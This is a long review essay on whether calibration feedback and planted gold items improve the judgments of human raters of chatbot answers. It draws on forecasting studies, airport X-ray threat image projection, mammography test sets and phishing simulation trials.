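Recent work with people who judge model answers doesn't yet settle the question. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven trained annotators coded chatbot responses for 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded again. The researchers compared both rounds with labels from three experts. The workshop covered how to apply the categories, so any improvement would mainly show that the annotators had learned the guidelines. The paper describes one shared calibration set, and if both rounds used it, annotators could also have remembered the decisions made about particular items in the workshop.

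*More than a Judge* (2026) has a better design for measuring transfer, though its participants reported faults in apps rather than rating answers. One group received feedback from an AI agent on its reports about a first app, then reported on a second. The other group reported on the second app before receiving any feedback. Comparing the two groups' first reports on the second app, before any feedback on those reports, shows whether earlier feedback helps with new work.

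With preference raters, the same comparison would need one more group. Some raters would see the right answer and the reason after each gold item, some would see only their running score, and the rest would get no feedback. All would start with the same worked examples of the guidelines, then judge new pairs without feedback. These pairs would include persuasive answers with kinds of error absent from the training, as well as equally persuasive correct answers. If the raters who saw only a score did as well as those who saw the answers, any benefit from feedback would more likely be due to attention than to seeing the answers. If seeing the answers helped only with the kinds of error in the training, raters would have learned little beyond how to recognise those errors.

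## Does calibration feedback improve judgment, and does it carry over to new questions?

Calibration feedback tells people how their confidence compares with their accuracy, for example that they are right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. It often makes people less overconfident. In most experiments, though, it hardly changed which answers they chose, and the benefit carried over only partly, or not at all, to other kinds of question. A rater given this feedback may therefore express more doubt but still choose a wrong answer that sounds persuasive.

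### The Brier score and its parts

Forecasters often grade stated probabilities with the Brier score. For each item, they take the probability a person gave to an event, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score belongs to the family of "proper" scoring rules, which Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes as the standard way to grade probabilistic predictions. Under a proper rule, people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected Brier score for saying f is

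p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right disappears when f equals p. The second doesn't depend on what the person says.

Suppose a rater picks the right answer on 70 of 100 items and always says she is 90% sure. Her penalty is 0.01 for each right choice and 0.81 for each wrong one, so her average penalty is 0.25, no better than if she had said 50% every time. After feedback, she learns to say 70%, which lowers her average penalty to 0.21 and makes her perfectly calibrated. But she still chooses the same 30 wrong answers, so the feedback makes no difference to a chatbot trained on her choices alone.

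Dividing the score into parts makes this easier to see. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, use the usual division:

Brier score = base-rate variance + calibration − discrimination

Base-rate variance is b(1 − b), where b is how often the event happens. It depends on the questions, so the person answering can't change it. The other two parts are calculated by grouping the judgments by stated probability. Calibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened in that group, so zero is perfect. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's rate and b. It grows as a person gets better at distinguishing cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't, an ability that d′ measures on a different scale.

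For a rater, the event can be "the left answer is better". If she is 90% sure that the right-hand answer is better, she gives the event a probability of 10%. The table assumes that each side is correct half the time and that the rater is equally accurate on both.

| Rater | Right choices (of 100) | Base-rate variance | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% sure | 70 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
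| Learns to say 70% | 70 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Still 90% sure, but catches ten more errors | 80 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The rater in the last row is still overconfident, but she has the best score and gives the developer ten more correct labels. An operator who looked only at calibration would prefer the second rater.

The discrimination score depends on how the event is defined. If the event were "my choice is right", the first two raters would both score zero, because each gives the same number on every item. Stone and Opel warn that discrimination measured this way can miss real skill. It does measure whether people know which of their own choices to doubt, which is what an operator needs when deciding which items to send to an expert.

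### Three kinds of feedback

Much of the disagreement about whether feedback works comes from using the word for three different things. Outcome feedback shows whether one judgment was right. Performance feedback is about a person's judgments as a whole, such as how often they are right when they say they are 90% sure. Environmental feedback is about the task itself, and Stone and Opel give the example of telling a doctor that pneumonia often comes with a high fever.

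Gold items that show the rater the correct answer give her outcome feedback, and an explanation of that answer may add some environmental feedback. A running accuracy score is performance feedback, but it doesn't measure calibration unless the rater has also stated her confidence.

Stone and Opel compared performance and environmental feedback on the same task. They recruited 84 students who knew little about art history, showed them slides of artworks, and named two periods for each. The students gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it came from the later one. They judged 100 slides, spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups, and then judged 100 new slides. Half of each set was hard and half was easy, based on an earlier trial with other students.

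The 29 students in the performance group each received a graph of their own calibration and two to five minutes of individual advice, mostly about avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. The 30 students in the environmental group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides from the first round. Both feedback groups could consult their notes during the second test. Another 25 students did an unrelated task.

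| Slides and group | Correct | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no feedback | 58.2% → 60.4% | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| Hard, performance | 56.2% → 58.3% | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Hard, environmental | 57.0% → 71.4% | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Easy, no feedback | 74.8% → 79.4% | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 0.175 → 0.153 |
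| Easy, performance | 72.6% → 74.6% | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.187 → 0.176 |
| Easy, environmental | 73.9% → 81.1% | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.177 → 0.152 |

On the hard slides, performance feedback cut overconfidence by 8 points but did not improve discrimination. The lecture raised accuracy by 14 points and improved discrimination, but left overconfidence about the same. On the easy slides, the lecture nearly tripled overconfidence.

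Some of the differences in the table are less certain than they appear. On the easy slides, students without feedback also improved. Overconfidence did not fall clearly more after performance feedback than it did for them, and discrimination did not rise clearly more after the lecture. On the hard slides, the performance group's Brier score of 0.259 was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

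The performance group improved mainly by avoiding the ends of the scale. Students in the other two groups answered 0% and 100% more often than anything else, and those answers were among the worst calibrated. After performance feedback, students rarely gave those answers and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. This is a sensible way to reduce overconfidence, but it requires no new knowledge of art.

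Stone and Opel think the lecture raised confidence because it presented the features of each period as firm rules. Students knew they had learned something useful but couldn't tell how much. In an earlier experiment that Stone and Opel describe, people studied samples of European and American handwriting, which raised their accuracy without raising their confidence. Those participants had to work out the rules for themselves, and may have expected less of the rules as a result.

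A training course for raters could easily have the same problem as the lecture. If the operator teaches raters that persuasive wrong answers often contain invented statistics, they may catch more of these answers but also become too sure of any answer whose statistics check out. The art students judged 100 new slides, but the slides came from the same four periods, and the students saw them minutes after the lecture with their notes available. Nobody tested them on a period the lecture had left out, which would be a closer parallel to a new kind of error.

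### Telling people their score doesn't teach them the task

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared calibration feedback, outcome feedback and discrimination feedback, which tells people their discrimination score. Participants forecast the results of football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each, and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved calibration, with all of the improvement coming between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had hardly any effect, and discrimination feedback did little more.

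This is not very surprising, because a forecaster who hears that she can't tell winning teams from losing ones still doesn't know what to look for. For the same reason, showing a rater her d′ each week would probably do little to raise it.

Stone and Opel discuss one apparent exception, a 1988 experiment by Sharp and colleagues in which performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Participants wrote their own answers to general knowledge questions, and the researchers left out more than a third of the questions because people hadn't answered them. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback merely led people to use a greater number of distinct probabilities, which can raise the discrimination score without any increase in skill.

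Outcome feedback sometimes helps more than it helped Benson and Önkal's forecasters. Baranski and Petrusic found that feedback after each trial on difficult perceptual tasks improved resolution, and Milička's Czech participants got better at recognizing machine-written passages with feedback. Repeated correction can teach people the patterns in one model's writing, whereas last week's football score is a much weaker guide to next week's.

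Outcome feedback can raise or lower people's confidence, depending on how well it suggests they are doing. Stone and Opel compare two studies. In the first, by Arkes and colleagues, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the right answers became slightly underconfident on 30 later questions, while the others remained overconfident. In the second, by Stankov and Crawford, people who received outcome feedback on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

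Visible gold items could make a rater overconfident or underconfident. A rater who gets 19 of 20 easy gold items right has good reason to feel competent, and she may then be too confident when she judges a persuasive wrong answer about medicine. A few gold items with persuasive wrong answers would give her a more accurate idea of her limits, but if she saw little else, she might lose confidence on ordinary items that she judges well.

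### Carry-over to other questions

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the best-known attempt to train calibration. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions and received detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had seemed well calibrated on some tasks before training.

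Such a quick gain looks more like an adjustment than a new skill. A person who learns that she is right only 75% of the time when she says she is 90% sure can lower all her confidence ratings at once. That adjustment suits a new task only if she is overconfident there by about the same amount.

A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, found that trained people had kept the adjustment but were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their former trainees three months to a year after training. They compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts familiar with calibration research, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

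| Group | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) | Share of answers given with 100% confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +5.7 | 22.4% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | −2.9 | 9.6% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Experts | −6.8 | 7.7% | 97% | 0.60 |

The last column compares how much confidence rose from hard questions to easy ones with how much accuracy rose. A score of 1 means that confidence rose exactly as much as accuracy. The trained group scored 0.30, so when their accuracy rose by 10 points, their confidence rose by about 3. The untrained group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The experts were the most sensitive to difficulty, but all eight were underconfident because they had overcorrected in trying to avoid overconfidence.

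Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that their trained group may have looked well calibrated only because the new test was about as hard as the training questions. Confidence follows difficulty so weakly that each group has some level of difficulty at which its average confidence matches its accuracy. For the untrained group, that was a test on which they would get about 78% of the questions right, and for the trained group about 63%. The trained group got about 68% right on the new test, about the same as in training.

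Items can vary in difficulty without any sign that raters can see. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of ordinary items and reports 95% confidence, but is right on only 35% of persuasive ones, like Wen's readers. If her sensitivity were 0.30, her confidence would fall by 18 points on the persuasive items while her accuracy fell by 60, so she would still report 77% confidence. A sensitivity of 0.30 is a generous guess, because the experiment's trivia questions didn't come with arguments for the wrong city, and a well-argued wrong answer may raise her confidence instead of lowering it.

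### From general knowledge to a profession

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) reports a small experiment on whether people apply general calibration training to their own field. The participants were 54 current or recent petroleum engineering students. They answered each question with a range that they were 80% sure contained the true value. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time.

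After a first general knowledge test, 25 participants received a document that explained overconfidence, graphed their own results and advised them on how to improve, for example by giving wider ranges. The other 29 received nothing. Both groups then took a second general knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

| Test | Trained group's ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| General knowledge, before training | 42% |
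| General knowledge, after training | about 60% |
| Petroleum engineering, after training | 50% |

The untrained group stayed at around half on all three tests. Trained participants clearly did better than untrained ones on the second general knowledge test, but not on petroleum. They scored about 8 points higher on petroleum than on their own first test, so Babadimas and colleagues concluded that some carry-over may have occurred but was incomplete. The comparison with the untrained group seems safer, because part of the 8 points may reflect the trained group's lower starting score. However, the researchers moved two people who failed a quiz about the feedback into the untrained group, which makes that comparison less reliable than a fully random one.

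More than half of the participants had already had some teaching on calibration, but they were no better calibrated than the rest. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that people don't realise that a lesson learned on general knowledge applies in their own field, and suggest reminding them to use it. An operator could put a reminder above each confidence question, though nobody has shown that this would help with persuasive answers.

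They also discuss a 1999 study by Bornstein and Zickafoose that found one kind of carry-over. Training on general knowledge questions reduced people's overconfidence in their eyewitness memory. Calibration and resolution didn't improve, so people became less sure of their memories without getting better at knowing which ones to trust.

### A course that lowered confidence

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) studied 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who were trained to avoid overconfidence but weren't overconfident to begin with. The analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours, which taught two techniques and included six practice tests with both outcome and performance feedback.

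The first technique was an imaginary bet. An analyst who says she is 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise her confidence, and if she prefers the wheel, she should lower it. The second technique was to assume that the answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

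Before and after the course, analysts judged 20 statements true or false, such as that New York had more people than Tokyo, and gave their confidence each time. For each of 20 cities, they also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained its population. On the ranges, the analysts were overconfident before the course and much better calibrated afterwards. On the true-or-false statements, they began underconfident and became more so. Accuracy on those statements was 80% before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

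Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mostly lowered analysts' confidence, not made them better at monitoring their own accuracy. Better monitoring should have raised their confidence on the statements. Also, the analysts who improved most on one task didn't tend to improve on the other. The course warned far more about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and thinking of reasons to be wrong lowers everyone's confidence. There was no untrained group, so some of the change might have come from taking a second test. But practice alone doesn't easily explain why calibration got better on one task and worse on the other.

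The true-or-false statements resemble preference rating more closely than the ranges do, since the analyst chooses one of two options and says how sure she is. An operator who trained and tested raters on ranges would have judged the course a success and returned less confident raters to their queue. It would be safer to measure raters' confidence on the actual rating task first, then tell each rater whether to raise or lower it.

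Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, tested automatic feedback of a kind that an operator could give cheaply. In two experiments with 610 and 871 people, participants chose which of two cities had more people and said how confident they were. One group got no feedback. Participants in a second group learned whether each answer was right and saw their percentage correct after each block of questions. Those in a third group also saw a score for each judgment, designed to be easy to understand, and learned after each block how over- or underconfident they had been. Calibration did not improve in either feedback group.

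The earlier successes usually involved more personal help. Stone and Opel gave participants individual advice, and they report that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff discussed the results with each participant for five to ten minutes after every session. This help may explain the difference in results, but no experiment here varied the personal advice while keeping the numerical feedback the same. Martin and Mandel had far more participants than the laboratory studies and used a task close to a rater's, so anyone planning to put a calibration score on a dashboard should give their result a lot of weight.

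Researchers have also disputed whether people can learn a general ability to judge their own accuracy. In 2019, Carpenter and colleagues reported that several sessions of feedback on confidence improved how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy on a visual task. Rouy and colleagues replied in 2022 that the first session had not rewarded accurate confidence, and that the instructions had not matched the rewards in later sessions. When they corrected both problems, they found no improvement.

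In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) conclude on theoretical grounds that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. They argue that without outcome feedback, a person should expect good calibration only if she regards the events as independent. Answers from a single chatbot may not be independent, because they can share errors. Suppose ten answers all rely on the same medical claim, and a rater thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true. She should say 80% for each answer, but either all ten are right or all ten are wrong, so she will look badly miscalibrated in both cases.

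### What the forecasting tournaments add

The most encouraging results come from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers predicted world events, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon by a certain date. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take an hour of training or none.

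The training warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a short quiz with feedback on accuracy. It also advised looking at how often similar events have happened, averaging several opinions, and using statistical models where they fit. It therefore combined calibration training with help on the task.

| Condition | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence |
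|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

One hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the forecasting year. It also held across questions on many subjects that forecasters hadn't seen during training, so it is better evidence of carry-over than most of the laboratory studies. But more than half of the improvement came from lower confidence. Training raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, while working in a team raised it by about two.

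All the forecasters, trained or not, saw their Brier scores regularly and competed on leaderboards. Moore and colleagues suspect that this regular feedback helped the training last. But forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one, so the feedback produced no visible improvement over the years. The volunteers were also unusual in that nearly two-thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on research. A rater with three minutes per item has much less time to apply advice about historical comparisons.

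In a 2014 study of the first two years of the same tournament, Mellers and colleagues credited training, teamwork and the grouping of strong forecasters together with improving individual forecasters' overall performance. The Brier score can improve through better calibration, better discrimination or both, so the table above is more informative for an operator who wants more correct choices.

A smaller study also found some carry-over to a new subject. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of general training, unrelated to football, on the harder version of an app slightly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. They compared trained and untrained students matched on their characteristics,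 and call the result a proof of concept because the effect was modest.

Raters also differ from sports fans and volunteer forecasters because the answers they judge can be written to win them over, whereas a football match is just uncertain.

### Uses of calibrated confidence in rating

Even if calibration feedback doesn't change a rater's choices, her confidence can help the operator use them, for example by giving confident votes more weight. If raters judge independently, the odds rule for weighting votes by accuracy also works with each vote's stated confidence. Suppose one rater is 90% sure of answer A, and two others are each 60% sure of B. The combined odds favour A by 9 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). But if the first rater is right only 60% of the time when she says 90%, her vote should count for 1.5, and the odds favour B.

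Calibration feedback might correct a rater's confidence numbers, but the operator can also correct them without training her. If she says she is 90% confident on 100 gold items but gets only 70 right, the software can treat her 90% as 70% (give or take about 9 points, the 95% margin) without telling her. The correction fails when the gold items are easier or harder than the ordinary ones, a problem that also limits training. It also needs updating if she changes how she uses the scale.

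No such correction can supply doubts that a rater doesn't have. Suppose an operator can afford to send 50 of every 100 items to an expert who is right 90% of the time. Three invented raters each choose correctly on 70 of the 100, but differ in where they are sure:

| Rater's confidence | Items the expert reviews | Correct labels after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 50 chosen at random | 80 |
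| Sure of 50 (45 right), unsure of 50 (25 right) | The 50 she is unsure of | 90 |
| Sure of 50 (30 right), unsure of 50 (40 right) | The 50 she is unsure of | 75 |

The first rater is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help the operator sort the items. The second knows where she is likely to be wrong, so the expert sees 25 of her 30 mistakes. The third was misled by 20 persuasive answers and is sure of all of them, so sending the expert only the items she doubts is worse than choosing at random.

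Calibration feedback may have a drawback. After receiving it, Benson and Önkal's participants used fewer different probabilities, and Stone and Opel's gave probabilities closer to the middle of the scale. If a rater responds by saying 70% to everything, her Brier score may improve, but the operator can no longer use her probabilities to sort her labels. Showing her which items she had been too sure of would be more useful than advising her to be less sure in general.

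Training can make people's most confident answers more accurate. In the 500-question test, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants were certain of about 48 answers each and wrong on about two of those, while untrained participants were certain of about 112 and wrong on about 17. An operator could accept the trained group's certain answers with little checking, although there would be fewer of them. The tournament results are a reason to test such answers before accepting them elsewhere. Forecasts made with 100% confidence came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those made with 95% confidence, and trained forecasters also showed this drop in accuracy at the top of the scale.

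Sorting labels by rater confidence works worst on persuasive answers, because a rater who has been convinced has no reason to ask for help. In the film trivia experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult wrong AI advice were far more confident than accurate. An operator should compare confidence with accuracy separately for persuasive gold items, and send experts the doubtful labels along with a random sample of the confident ones.

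## What happened when planted tests were used in airports, email and radiology?

Planted tests have a better record at airports than in email. Projected images of weapons measure an airport screener's performance fairly well once the screener has seen a few hundred of them. Frequent practice with feedback also helped screeners find weapons they hadn't trained on, as long as the shapes were similar to ones they had. When employers sent staff fake phishing emails and gave a short lesson to anyone who clicked, there was little or no drop in clicking.

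### A weapon that isn't in the bag

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb in the luggage X-rays they search, so threat image projection gives them planted threats to find. While a screener works, the software takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat from the airport's library and adds it in a random position to the image of a randomly chosen passenger's bag. The European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and the software added threats to about 3% of bags.

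A screener who suspects something presses a button. If the threat was projected, she sees a message to that effect and inspects the bag again without it. She also gets a message if she misses a projected threat. If she stops a bag with no projection, she is notified of that, and the bag gets a further search. The software records her hit rate, the share of projected threats she found. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

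Threat image projection, which plants images of forbidden items in X-rays of ordinary bags, is a form of visible gold. As with an unbalanced gold set, a screener can raise her hit rate by stopping more bags. In cabin baggage, the system can't easily count false alarms, since a screener who stops a bag with no projection may have found a real forbidden item, such as a large bottle of liquid. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a projection, while one raised an alarm on 19% of such bags.

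Hold baggage screening allows a better test design because the screeners never see the passengers or their luggage, so the software can show a stored image of a whole bag. In Hofer and Schwaninger's second study, half of the stored bags were harmless, so the test could measure each screener's actual false-alarm rate. Including persuasive correct answers in a gold set similarly measures how often each rater marks a correct answer as wrong.

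### How many images a fair score needs

A score is reliable if differences between people's scores come mostly from real differences between the people and not from luck. Reliability runs from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). Hofer and Schwaninger estimated it by correlating screeners' hit rates on even days with their hit rates on odd days. For 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. Comparing successive periods instead gave at most 0.58. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, the even-odd correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and above 0.9 with six or more.

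The cabin screeners found nearly all of their projected threats, so their scores differed little. The hold-baggage images were harder. In them, each threat always appeared in the same place in the same bag, so chance had less influence on an image's difficulty.

Buser and colleagues had far more data, with almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 cabin screeners over four years. They split each screener's images into two halves at random, correlated the two hit rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. Reliability grew with the number of images just as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should:

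r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a test and r_k is the reliability of a test k times as long. The number of images needed per screener came out as follows:

| Reliability | Average over four years | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 | 728 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect a person's job. The average screener saw 345 projected images in half a year, and in the last half-year no screener saw the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9.

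The requirement doubled because the average hit rate rose above 90%, and screeners who find almost everything are hard to rank. The hit rate may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they came to know the images, but the data aren't enough to tell which. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the hit rate gets close to 90%.

By the same formula, a test of 20 images would have a reliability of about 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores would be luck. Preference raters probably differ from one another more than certified screeners do, which would make a short test somewhat more reliable. An operator with a few months of gold results can estimate the reliability of its own test by splitting the results in half and running the same calculation.

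### Does the score say anything about real threats?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing. Airports check this with covert tests, where someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests with the hit rates of the 468 screeners involved. The screeners found the item 79% of the time. The odds of finding it were nearly 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation in hit rate, so a screener one standard deviation above the average would find roughly 85% of the items, and one the same distance below would find roughly 72%.

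I would put more weight on this result than on an earlier, smaller one.

Mitroff and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.31 between projected-image scores and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. Even in the larger study, screeners did better on projected images than on covert tests, so a screener with a 90% hit rate on projected images wouldn't necessarily find 90% of real weapons. The hit rate does help predict which screeners will find more of them. Operators want gold scores to predict which raters will do better in the same way, but this evidence is about measuring people, not training them.

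### When the planted image looks planted

Some projected threats are recognizable as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from an airport, and based on those ratings, 34% were either visibly artificial or showed an unrealistic scene. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a purse too small to hide it. A screener who learns to look for such flaws could score well and still miss a real gun.

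The flaws had only a small effect on detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images in a simulated shift for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Threats lying at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through another object were not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

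Easy bags distorted the score much more. The detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers left out the least cluttered bags, which a smuggler would presumably avoid. An operator who plants errors in short, simple answers could likewise overestimate how well raters catch errors, even if no rater notices that the errors are planted.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute this to a shift in response bias, in which screeners who almost never see a threat become less willing to report one.

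Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2. If half of all bags held a threat and she had no bias toward stopping or passing bags, she would stop 84% of the dangerous bags and 16% of the harmless ones. After months without a threat, she wants stronger evidence before she stops a bag. If her response bias (c) rises from 0 to 0.8, she stops 58% of the dangerous bags and 4% of the harmless ones. Her d′ is still 2, but she misses 42% of threats instead of 16%.

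Projected threats make threats more common, which pushes the screener back towards reporting them. That is useful at an airport, where a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search. But a higher hit rate after an airport introduces projection need not reflect any new skill. Similarly, if an operator fills raters' queues with persuasive wrong answers, the raters may just come to expect them, as Le's workers did with "Not Matching", and the gain may disappear when the operator stops adding them.

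Buser and colleagues warn that this feedback could mislead screeners who see only projected threats, because they may assume a bag is safe when told that nothing was projected. Covert tests remind them that a threat can also be real.

In radiology, a mammography test set is a collection of past breast X-rays for which doctors already know who had cancer. Well under 1% of women who come for routine screening have the disease, so a test set with a realistic mix would need thousands of cases to include a few dozen cancers. Test sets therefore contain a much higher proportion of cancers than clinics see, and radiologists know they are being tested. They may be more willing to report a cancer on the test than at work, so their scores could differ from their clinical records even if they distinguish cancer from non-cancer equally well in both settings.

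Only comparing readers' test scores with their own clinical results can show how well the scores reflect their clinical work. The airport figures can't replace that comparison, because screeners see projected threats during real work, not in a separate test. An entry quiz made up entirely of gold items is more like the mammography test set than the airport checks.

### Practice that carried over to new weapons

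The best evidence of transfer comes from two mid-sized European airports, where 372 screeners practised on a computer for about 20 minutes a week. At each airport, one group used an adaptive program and the other used a conventional one, which differed between the airports. The adaptive program drew on hundreds of threats, seen from up to 72 angles, and more than 6,000 bags. It began with easy views. As the screener improved, it showed threats at harder angles, covered by other objects and in more cluttered bags. After every image, it showed whether the screener's answer was right and made any threat flicker on the screen.

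Everyone took the same test before training and again after three and six months. The test showed 128 bags, each once with a threat and once without, and gave no feedback. Half of the threats were in the adaptive program's library, and each of the others resembled one that was. The table gives the gain in d′ after three months, in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Group | Screeners | Threats in the adaptive library | Similar threats outside it |
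|---|---|---|---|
| First airport, adaptive | 97 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| First airport, conventional | 112 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Second airport, adaptive | 84 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Second airport, conventional | 79 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Most of the gain carried over to threats the screeners had never practised on. The conventional groups reportedly trained just as long, so training time alone doesn't explain the gain. Their programs had far fewer threats, showed them from fewer angles and didn't adapt to the trainee.

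It is less certain how widely the skill applies. The researchers acknowledge that the new threats may have looked so much like the old ones that screeners were recognising familiar shapes. In earlier work by Smith and colleagues, detection dropped sharply when new images from the same categories replaced the trained ones. One of the researchers had also written the papers that describe the adaptive program, and the researchers don't report assigning screeners to groups at random. The screeners knew they were being tested, and half of the test images contained a threat. Nobody checked whether the trained screeners found more weapons in covert tests.

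### Fake phishing emails

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link, open a file or give away a password. Many employers test their staff with harmless versions. In the usual design, called embedded training, anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake. Embedded training is a form of visible gold that gives feedback only to people who fail.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment in which 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight fake emails. A random half saw an optional training page after falling for one. The half offered training clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half. The researchers suggest that the page may have given employees a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

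A larger trial had a slightly better result. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly test emails. The health system had randomly divided the employees into five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after a click, and the fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the fifth group, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower.

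The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about Outlook passwords was clicked by 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the holiday policy by 30.8%. On the holiday email, untrained staff clicked 31.0% of the time and the trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%. An employer who tested staff with the holiday email one month and the password email the next would see the click rate fall by 29 points even if staff had learned nothing.

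Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained people before the test instead of after a mistake. At a US financial technology firm, 6,023 employees had a compulsory lecture with a quiz, 6,026 had the same lecture plus interactive exercises, and 462 had no training until afterwards. Each then received one fake email. Three security staff had graded the emails by how many warning signs they contained and how well they fitted the firm's normal business. Training made no significant difference overall, but click rates rose from 7.0% on easy emails to 15.0% on hard ones.

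| Trial | People | When the lesson came | Clicks, trained compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | After a click, optional | 0.9 points more |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | After a click, optional | 1.7 points fewer |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Before the email, compulsory | 0.7 points more (not significant) |

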